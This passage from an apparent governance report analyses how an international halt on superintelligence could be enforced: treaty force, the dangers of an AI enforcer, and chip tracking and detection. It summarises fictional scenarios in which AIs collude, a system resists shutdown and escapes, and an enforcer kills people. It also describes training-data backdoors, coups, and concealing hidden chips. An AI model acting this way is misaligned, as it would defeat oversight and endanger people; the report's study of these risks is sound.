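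The agency itself would be as weak as the IAEA. All the force would come from states, so the draft authorises them to act but does not increase their ability to do so. To prevent a wider war, every party would also promise in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. A nuclear power whose data centre had been attacked might not feel bound by that promise.

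The legal basis is also contestable. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and argues that threats as fast and large as superintelligence may require acting before one occurs. Parties could consent to this among themselves, but the draft also authorises force against parties that have left and states that never joined, which a treaty doesn't normally bind. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. This would lengthen Schelling's rearmament schedule considerably, provided that the state cooperates.

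### Punishment by the forbidden system itself

One proposal relies on the AI a violator is building to punish the violator. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks a broadly endorsed limit on AI should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it would recognise the violation as treachery, and could punish its makers or refuse to reward them.

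This would meet Iklé's demand for a penalty that exceeds the violator's gain, without requiring a sacrifice from any other state. Nobody would need to build a rival system, inspect anything or send an army. It is also the only arrangement here in which the violator's success makes the punisher stronger.

A government might build an AI that obeys only its owners. Manheim accepts that this is possible but calls it disastrous and self-defeating, because nobody could trust a system that ignores commitments and shared norms. Officials running a secret project, however, might consider an AI trustworthy precisely because it follows their orders and disregards everyone else's norms. They could train it to be loyal and remove discussion of the agreement from its training data. They would still have to worry that the training had failed, which might deter some of them. Manheim claims only a marginal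 shift in incentives.

### If the advantage comes first

The other responses work only if the violator can still be hurt when they are carried out. They might fail if its AI had already given it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with the lesser degree might have a cyberweapon that could wreck any country's infrastructure, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it could also find their submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down their missiles, it would have the greater degree, and they would be at its mercy.

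The other parties could still make a threat against the lesser advantage, but it would be the kind Schelling worried about, since they would have to risk their own cities to punish a breach that had so far destroyed nothing. The threat might be credible if they feared conquest or extinction. Sabotage, sanctions and military strikes would all come too late against the greater advantage. Manheim's punishment could still work, because it depends on what the AI values rather than on what other states can do.

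How long the parties would have to respond to a violation is very uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that do AI research by themselves and speed it up tenfold, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, if the parties took 60 days to agree on a response, the violator would make 600 days' worth of progress while they made 60, a lead of about 18 months. That is nearly three times ChinaTalk's estimate of the present American lead over China. But research might instead level off after a few easy gains.

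Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. It had few bombs at first, though, and a superintelligence could presumably help its owner exploit a lead faster than American officials did.

The best argument that enforcement between states requires parity is that a standing enforcer as capable as the violator might make a late response succeed. But states could instead respond before anyone has an advantage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would permit this. It prohibits undeclared clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about half a million dollars in 2025, and it presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A party could therefore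 use today's spies, saboteurs or aircraft against a hidden data centre while workers were still installing the racks.

Acting that early means acting on weaker evidence. Satellite images can't show what the chips in a half-built data centre are for. A state that guesses wrong may bomb a weather forecasting centre, and the Council would review the mistake only afterwards.

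## Whether such an enforcer would be the most dangerous system in the world

A standing enforcer that could defeat a finished superintelligence would spare governments from having to bomb half-built data centres on weak evidence, but it could also defeat those governments. If the parity claim is right, the parties would be protecting themselves from dangerous AI by building a system more dangerous than most of those they feared.

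The inference that such an enforcer would be the most dangerous system in the world rests on four of its features. It would be at least as capable as any other AI. It would have access to networks, satellite images and trade records worldwide, since a hidden data centre could be anywhere. It would have authority to act on what it found, perhaps within hours. And there would be nobody stronger to stop it if it went wrong.

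Other systems and organisations have only some of these features. An unreleased model in a sealed laboratory may be extremely capable but have no access to the outside world. A spy agency has plenty of access, but a government can cut its budget or dismiss its head. The crew of a nuclear submarine could destroy dozens of cities, but other navies have submarines too. Only an enforcer has no stronger party to check it, because an enforcer that does its job well stops anyone from building a rival, as Goertzel's AI Nanny was meant to do. People therefore have fewer ways to correct it as it becomes more effective.

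### Polecats, foxes and lions

People worried about guardians of this kind long before computers. Hobbes wanted a sovereign strong enough to overawe everyone, but John Locke thought people would lose more than they gained by submitting to an absolute ruler. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he mocked people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also argued that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men, because the commander is no more likely to have good intentions than any of them, and his force is 100,000 times greater.

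The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) that a government strong enough to protect property rights and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Making the government weaker doesn't solve the problem, because it would then fail to protect citizens from one another.

The computer scientist Bill Joy raised a related objection in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Eric Drexler and others had suggested defending the natural world against self-copying nanomachines with a shield of other nanomachines that would work like an immune system. Joy replied that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the natural world.

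Locke's lion is dangerous because it is hungry, whereas Joy's shield does damage by mistaking friend for foe. An AI enforcer could make the same kind of mistake, for example by shutting down a hospital network that it had wrongly identified as a training cluster. Such a mistake may be reversible if people can overrule the enforcer in time. The more lasting dangers come from the enforcer's aims and from the people who control it.

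### The enforcer's own aims

Muehlhauser and Salamon objected in 2012 that making an AI Nanny safe would take most of the work of making any superintelligence safe. The objection applies equally to an enforcer that is only as capable as the systems it polices. Its designers would have to choose its aims, train it to have those aims and no others, check that the training had worked, and make sure the aims survived each upgrade. A developer who could do all this for an enforcer could do much of it for any other superintelligence.

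The objection matters most for timing. The parties want an enforcer because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they hope to find out during the delay the enforcer would create. If they need most of the answer before they can build the enforcer, the enforcer can't give them time to find it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, puts the steps in the same order. In the scenario, rival powers jointly design a superintelligence that is bound to carry out a treaty. *AI 2027* describes this as impossible today but easy once developers can reliably give superintelligences the aims they intend, because a developer who can train a system to follow a company's rules can also train it to follow a treaty.

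An enforcer could still be useful once careful developers know how to build safe systems, because careless developers might ignore the method and malicious ones might not want it. Part of the objection wouldn't apply to a less capable enforcer, because its designers would be more likely to notice that its aims were wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument is strongest against an enforcer too intelligent for anyone to test properly.

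Good behaviour would prove little about such a system's aims. *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but can then only observe that the model seems to be following them so far. An enforcer with bad aims would have an obvious reason to behave well until it had enough power, so a first decade of good behaviour would not distinguish it from an enforcer with good aims.

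### Seizure by a few people

An enforcer with no aims of its own could serve whoever controlled it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. They describe three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties built in, and exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

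*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways plotters could take over the AI systems that control an army: political pressure, hidden backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, or a cyberattack. All of these would work at least as well against an AI enforcer. The enforcer would already be inside other countries' networks and have a legal right to disable their computers, so a coup that used it might look like ordinary enforcement for the first few hours.

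Plotters might not need to command the enforcer. A technician could slip examples into its training data that teach it to ignore any data centre whose equipment sends a particular code. The enforcer would still pass every test that didn't include the code. The technician's government could then build a forbidden system without interference while the enforcer held everyone else to the limit.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful abilities among several overseers. Rival states have good reason to audit an enforcer thoroughly, since each would suspect the others of tampering with it. That is an advantage over a system that one government builds alone. But each team of auditors also needs close access to the enforcer, and one of its members could be the technician who tampers with it.

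### Lasting misuse by lawful owners

An enforcer that did exactly what its lawful owners told it to do could also be dangerous, because the owners could misuse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police forces, intelligence services and armies keep a government responsive to what people want. A government can't antagonise its own forces too much, or harm the people they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders. Automating them weakens both checks, and a government with good enough AI might predict and shut down protests before they had any effect.

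An enforcer built to find hidden data centres would monitor purchases, electricity use and perhaps private messages. The same information would help its owners find tax evaders, journalists' sources or strike organisers. The parties could vote to extend its mandate to any of these targets without breaking a rule, and there would be no backdoor for an auditor to find.

An enforcer could also be misused to keep things as they are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by shaping international regulation. Under a halt, a country six months behind at the start would stay six months behind for as long as the enforcer worked. It might accept this for ten years to avoid extinction but object to it after fifty.

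Better control over the enforcer's aims wouldn't reduce the danger from its owners and could increase it, because a perfectly obedient enforcer would never refuse an unjust order. Its designers could train it to refuse some orders, but they would then rely more on its aims and need to be confident in its judgement of what was unjust.

### Two versions of Consensus-1

In two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty between rival powers. The scenarios are fiction written to explore how such an arrangement might work, so they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is.

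In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems both have aims their makers didn't intend. They secretly agree to support each other against people. Each warns its own military about the other country's new weapons, and by 2029 both countries have armed themselves heavily. The two systems then propose peace, under which they would design a successor, Consensus-1, that would replace them both and want both countries to flourish.

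Cheating is dangerous because the replacement happens gradually. If one side broke the treaty when the change was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight all of its rival's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already ran the new system. Either side could set up hidden data centres, but the new system running on its own infrastructure would be bound to track them down. This addresses one of the hardest problems in enforcement, which is that a state controls the territory where its project is hidden.

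The treaty's mechanism works, but the treaty is a sham because the bargain written into Consensus-1 is between the two AI systems, and Consensus-1 inherits their distorted aims. It also has no rival. International monitors can see that America is replacing its chips, but they cannot see the new system's aims. Consensus-1 oversees cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and waits until people trust it. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

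AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. The leading American company has close competitors, and its rogue system, Agent-4, resists when the government orders the company to shut it down. Agent-4 escapes, persuades over a dozen governments to run copies of it, and allies itself with Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, whose aims are also bad. But Elara-3, built by an American competitor, has the aims its makers intended.

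Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they negotiate with Elara-3. Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will look after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The three systems design Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and this division of space, which they keep secret from all but a few senior Americans.

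Consensus-1 needs new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes most of a year. For the first few months, people enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips. Tamper-resistant devices that show auditors whether a server is training AI then replace these measures, and the data centres gradually come back online. The deal holds, and people survive and settle other galaxies, but they lose three-quarters of space for ever. The Chinese government learns too late that its own AI has betrayed it, and falls. The author notes that a breakdown followed by world war is also plausible, and that the version in which the deal holds was easier to model.

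Consensus-1 does what its designers want in both stories. People die in the first story, where neither designer cared about them, and survive in the second, where one designer did and had enough American computing power behind it to make a deal worthwhile. The outcome depends on who writes the enforcer's aims and how much bargaining power they have at the time. Nobody can renegotiate once Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's chips.

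Human governments judge badly in both stories. In the 2026 scenario, leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, because the AI systems can easily trick them, and because they have few options besides war. The author tried an ending in which Consensus-1 served many nations, but ran into problems and couldn't say whether they came from a lack of imagination or something real. If governments negotiated a treaty now, while AI systems can't yet outwit whole governments, the systems couldn't trick them so easily, but they might still have few options besides war.

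### Restricted cyber models

An enforcer would need to be skilled at breaking into computers if it had to ruin a hidden training run from a distance. The closest real case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyber risk in September 2026, the highest level on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI restricted the full abilities to a small group so that defenders could use them without making them available to everyone.

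The arrangement is based on the idea that a model's danger depends on who can use it and for what, as well as on what it can do. It hinders defenders outside the group, as Hugging Face found when safety filters interfered with its own investigation in July.

Restricting access to an attacking system makes it less likely that a criminal will get it, but exclusive access is one of the three things that Davidson and colleagues think would make a coup easier. An AI enforcer's overseers would face a harder version of that choice. Astra has no authority over anyone, and other companies have strong models of their own, whereas an enforcer at parity would have legal authority and, if it succeeded, no equals outside the agreement.

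### Aims, resources and scope

The most capable system isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. If the hidden project described earlier in this report finished training its system, that system might be as capable as the enforcer. People who had already broken a treaty would have built it in a hurry, without inspectors, so it could easily be more likely than the enforcer to have bad aims, although it would have less access to the rest of the world.

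How dangerous an enforcer would be also depends on its resources. Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario is far better at hacking than any human, but it treats escaping on its own as a last resort because it would have little computing power and no powerful allies. An enforcer confined to one modest data centre would face similar limits. So would one that could only send reports to governments. It could still mislead them into doing damage, but it couldn't do the damage itself.

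An enforcer with all four features would be among the most dangerous systems in the world. Whether it would be the most dangerous depends on what other systems existed, and on whether "no stronger party" also means that the other parties couldn't stop it by acting together.

### Stronger than each, weaker than all

Suppose we could measure power as a single quantity that combined computing, weapons and industry. The enforcer has 30 per cent of the world's total, the strongest state has 25, and all the other states together have 45. The enforcer outmatches any single state by at least 30 to 25, so it satisfies the parity claim. If every state resists it, they outmatch it by 70 to 30. If the strongest state stayed out, the others would still outmatch the enforcer by 45 to 30.

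They would lose if the strongest state took the enforcer's side, since the two would have 55 per cent between them. That state might have secretly captured the enforcer, or might like what it was doing. The other states are safe from the pair only if it has less than half of all power. But parity requires the enforcer to have at least as much power as the strongest state. Both conditions can hold only if the strongest state has less than a quarter of the total. If power means AI computing, the United States almost certainly has far more than that.

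The other states also have to act together. Suppose there are nine of them with 5 per cent each. If the strongest state leads the resistance, it needs only two of them to outweigh the enforcer, by 35 per cent to 30. If the strongest state stays neutral, seven of the nine must act together.

Weingast studied the same difficulty among citizens in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler who needs some support can abuse one group and keep the backing of the rest, and citizens who disagree about what counts as an abuse won't resist together. A constitution helps by setting clear limits, so that citizens expect one another to react when the ruler breaks them. An enforcer could likewise disable one small country's data centres on a false charge that other countries found convenient to believe. If it had a clear limit, such as a rule that it must never touch a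 power grid, a breach would signal to those countries that they should act together.

Multi-sovereign deterrence, proposed in 2026, would build such a balance into the agreement. An international body would concentrate most advanced AI hardware at a few monitored sites, away from cities, and could cut off a member that broke the rules. To stop the body, a large minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the hardware remotely without its consent. As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy a site without a vote.

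The low threshold is meant to prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project, while still requiring more than a handful of states. It would fail in the second aim if votes followed power in the example above, because the strongest state would have 25 of the members' 70 points, or about 36 per cent, and could use the switch alone. A state with a hidden project could also use the switch if it had enough allies to reach 30 per cent, and turn the enforcer off for the 100 days that the training run needed. A higher threshold would make that harder, but would also make it harder to stop an enforcer that had gone wrong.

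The switch also has to control every machine the enforcer runs on, which it wouldn't if the enforcer had copied itself elsewhere. And the parties have to be willing to use it. If their banks, hospitals and armies had come to rely on the enforcer, switching it off could do them so much harm that they would put up with a good deal of abuse first.

Rapid self-improvement could upset the balance of power even if no one voted to change it. If everyone's power grows at the same rate, the enforcer's share stays at 30 percent and the states' at 70. But suppose the enforcer's power doubles every three months and the states' power doubles every year. The enforcer then gains three doublings a year on the states. To match them, it must grow by a factor of 70/30 relative to them, or about 2.3, which takes 1.2 doublings. It would therefore become stronger than all the states together in about five months.

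The enforcer might pull further ahead of the rest of the world even if it grows by the same method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group that is simply further along the same growth curve as everyone else. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead in time becomes a larger and larger advantage. Suppose power doubles in the first 12 months, again in the next six, and again in the next three. After 18 months, a group on this schedule has four times its starting power. A group three months ahead has eight times that starting power, and the ratio between the two is still rising.

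Adding hardware requires factories and power stations, which take time to build and are hard to hide, so the parties could limit the enforcer's chips and check that the limit held. Software improvements are much harder to detect. The parties could also forbid the enforcer to improve itself, as Goertzel wanted, but a hidden project that let its own AI do so could then overtake it. A balance against the enforcer is easiest to keep if AI progress is slow for everyone, so it depends on the agreement already working fairly well.

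### Comparing the risks

A dangerous enforcer could still be worth having if the world was more dangerous without one. Let e be the chance that the enforcer itself causes a catastrophe, whether through its own aims, a seizure or misuse. Let r be the chance that a violator causes one if the enforcer doesn't. The total risk is then

e + (1 − e)r.

The table compares an enforcer at parity, a narrow enforcer of the kind Alexey Turchin has proposed, and no enforcer. All the values of e and r are invented for illustration, on the assumption that a narrow enforcer is much less dangerous in itself but lets more violators through.

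| | Risk from the enforcer (e) | Remaining risk (r) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer at parity | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Narrow enforcer | 1% | 12% | 12.9% |
| No enforcer | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The narrow enforcer comes out best by a small margin. The enforcer at parity would do better if its own risk were below about 8.3 per cent instead of 10, or if the narrow enforcer left a remaining risk above about 13.6 per cent instead of 12. Nobody can estimate either number to within a few percentage points, so we can conclude very little from the order of the first two rows. Both enforcers beat having none by a wider margin, but the enforcer at parity would be worse than none if its own risk exceeded about 15.8 per cent.

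The ranking also depends on how dangerous the world would be without any enforcer. In the table, an enforcer at parity cuts the 20 per cent risk to a quarter of its original level, and the narrow enforcer cuts it to three-fifths. With the same proportions and an original risk of 30 per cent, the total risk is 16.8 per cent with parity and 18.8 per cent with the narrow enforcer, so parity is safer. If the original risk is 10 per cent, the narrow enforcer lowers the total to 6.9 per cent, while parity raises it to 12.3 per cent. People who expect unpoliced AI to be very dangerous therefore have more reason to accept a powerful enforcer, even if they agree with others about how risky the enforcer is.

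Time can also reverse the order. Suppose the table covers ten years and the parties keep the enforcer for twenty. If the risk from the enforcer recurs in the second decade along with the risk from violators, the totals are 26.9 per cent for parity and 24.1 for the narrow enforcer. But if the enforcer's risk comes entirely from whether its makers gave it the right aims at the start, the parties run that risk only once, and the totals are 18.8 per cent for parity and 23.3 for the narrow enforcer. Seizure and misuse are closer to the recurring kind, since someone could try either under each new government.

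The formula also counts all catastrophes as equally bad. A violator's system might do terrible harm but leave survivors who could rebuild, while an enforcer that nobody could remove might keep a tyranny in place for centuries. If a catastrophe caused by the enforcer counted double, the expected harm at parity would be 2 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 24.5, compared with 20 for no enforcer and 13.9 for the narrow enforcer. The opposite weighting is reasonable for someone who thinks a violator's system would probably kill everyone and a captured enforcer would probably leave people alive.

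## Enforcement through chips and data centres

An enforcer wouldn't need to outwit a violator's AI if it could police the chips that AI depends on. An AI chip performs the same number of operations per second whatever system runs on it, and even a superintelligence would need chips to train its successor. Hardware enforcement therefore tracks the chips and largely ignores how intelligent the systems built with them are.

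The most detailed plan of this kind is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. The United States and China would run it jointly, each with a veto. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could give an existing model no more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. To enforce these limits, the parties would track chips, gather them into monitored sites, check what the chips are computing, and switch off any chips they can't check.

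### Tracking and gathering the chips

Tracking starts at the factory because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think just two or three plants may use the process that makes most AI chips, though they note that China is developing its own supply chain.

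Inspectors would record each chip when the factory finishes it and track it until it is installed at a declared site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, since a state could otherwise report 10,000 chips as scrap and then repair them. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

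A violator's AI could forge the paperwork, but inspectors can also count the chips. To fool a count, the violator would need convincing dummy chips, which inspectors could expose by testing a random sample. If a tenth of the chips at a site are dummies, a test of 50 chips has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing them all. If only one chip in a hundred is a dummy, inspectors need to test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. These odds don't depend on how intelligent the forger is, as long as the inspectors choose the sample themselves.

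Tracking new chips doesn't cover those already sold, so each party would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The draft allows 120 days for this, but its timetable is slower for small clusters. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents are expected to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

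Smuggled chips would be harder to gather. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the final owners are unlikely to appear in the makers' sales records.

### Checking what the chips compute

The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a finished model from training a new one. They would have cameras, power meters and network sensors, and each operator would declare its jobs. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart expect such computers to be hard to arrange, since each side would worry about leaking its secrets.

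The accounts also have to be nearly complete. At the rate used throughout this report, a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second, so 10,000 chips do about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> in a year. The MIRI limit is 0.8 per cent of that. An operator who could account for 99 per cent of the site's work would still have enough unexplained computing to train a forbidden model.

Another method that Scher and Thiergart find especially promising is making large training runs impractical at the site. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but connect the group to everything else through a slow link. This takes no AI and no access to the operator's code. Better training software can't speed up the link,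 but it might need to send less data over it, and researchers have already found ways to train across distant sites that communicate less often.

### Rules built into the chip

Putting inspectors in every data centre is expensive and exposes secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the hardware do the checking instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as a tamper-proof box that holds an AI chip and a small supervising processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count operations, stop the chip at an agreed limit, and prove that the owner had kept the rules without revealing what the chip was doing. It wouldn't need AI because it would apply fixed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled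 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the safeguards into new chips and fitting them to existing hardware.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists some simpler controls. One of them locates a chip by sending it a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the message had to go there and back.

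Another control is a metered licence, under which a chip stops after a set amount of work unless it receives new permission. To keep 10,000 stolen chips from reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, each licence would have to cover at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or just under three days' work for one chip. Aguirre suggests that each licence could require signatures from several parties, which would prevent any one government from controlling the world's chips.

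No AI can make a chip's reply travel faster than light, but an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can have a different machine reply in its place. Protecting the key therefore depends on the designers' skill relative to the attacker's. The designers also have to finish their work before the attacker does. If an AI system finds a flaw in 2030 in a chip designed in 2026, replacing the hardware could take years.

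Nobody has yet shown that these guarantees would withstand a determined state. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the sealed box as conceptual. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure controls of this kind. They expected the controls to take another two to five years and would rely on inspectors until then. Even with the controls available, the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install them.

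### Cutting the power

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the MIRI agreement requires the owner to switch them off and lets inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI developers use.) Once the chips are in a monitored building, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point.

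An enforcer can count chips, move them, slow their connections and cut their power without AI. AI could help it search trade records for missing chips, or judge from power readings whether a computing job matches what was declared. In both tasks, the violator's AI could try to mislead the enforcer's AI, so their relative skill would matter.

A state could also expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. The other parties would know at once, and would then have to decide how to respond to a state that was openly breaking the agreement.

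### Finding the chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They ask whether each remains solvable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, and they call the point at which a method stops working its "breaking point".

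Monitoring declared sites still works well if a violation takes only 100 chips rather than 100,000, because inspectors watch every chip either way. It becomes more expensive, since more people could commit a violation. Controlling new chips also still works, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. If less advanced chips became good enough, a secret factory might be feasible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the sites it supplied. Of the three tasks, enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips.

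A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, though the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a satellite can pick out the data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and millions of businesses each use a similar amount of power.

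Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is trying, the two researchers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The hidden project in this report's example has 10,000, so satellites might well find it if its owners were careless. But the owners could make it harder to find by generating their own electricity or putting the chips in a factory that already had cooling towers.

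Sales records help investigators track chips, but they leave large gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Even an inventory of 99 per cent of the 20.2 million would leave 202,000 chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

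The figure of 10,000 could be too high or too low. It rests on one public analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that their treatment of concealment is very uncertain. They leave out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, what happens after detection, and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home.

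The last omission is important because a government might hide the chips itself. Foreigners would then have to search for them with much less legal access, and the government's skill at hiding them would matter most.

If tracking keeps every new chip out of hidden sites, the hidden stock can't grow and will wear out within several years. The parties would have one difficult search for hidden chips at the start, and would then mainly have to keep new ones from reaching those sites.

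Dispersing chips makes them harder to find. A state could put 10,000 chips in a hundred containers and link them for one training run. Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips and would readily accept a 30 per cent higher cost to train across 20 such clusters.

### Choosing the training limit

The lower the training limit, the smaller the hidden sites inspectors must be able to find, and the proposed limits range over a factor of a thousand. MIRI's agreement sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10<sup>25</sup>. Both Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and others, set it at 10<sup>27</sup>, with reporting or licensing from 10<sup>25</sup>. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to pass each limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per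 second.

| Limit | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 790 years | 8 years | 10 months |

At MIRI's limit, one container of 100 chips could produce a forbidden model in less than a year, so inspectors would need to find sites a hundred times smaller than those that satellites reliably detect. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would divide all the times in the table by about two and a half. At a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, a site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it. A site that could reach it within a year would be about as large as the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten think someone could hide.

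A high limit is easier to enforce because it forbids less. The hidden project's 100-day run uses 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 3.5 per cent of the limit that Aguirre and Miotti propose. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so it is unclear whether a run of that size matters. Aguirre chose a limit above any training run known when he wrote in March 2025, and he adds other safeguards, such as licensing and strict legal liability for the riskiest systems. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the training compute of several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, to leave a margin for error. That margin must also allow for better training methods, which can make models trained within the limit more capable every year.

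### When the same task needs fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable system with less compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, a task that now needs a hundred times as much compute as a hidden cluster has will come within the cluster's reach after

ln(100) / ln(g) years.

The usual estimate of g is 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, and found faster growth than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. A value of 6 would fit that finding. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated g at between 16 and 60.

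Suppose inspectors can find every site with more than 10,000 chips. The table shows how many years until a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do the same work as fast as a larger number of chips can today.

| Efficiency growth a year | Needs 100,000 chips today | Needs 1 million | Needs 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
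| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ten million chips is about half the world's total, so the last column is close to the best starting position anyone could hope for. Hidden chips wear out, but that doesn't help the enforcer much. If half of them failed every three years while efficiency tripled each year, the remaining half would be 13 times as useful after three years as the original stock was.

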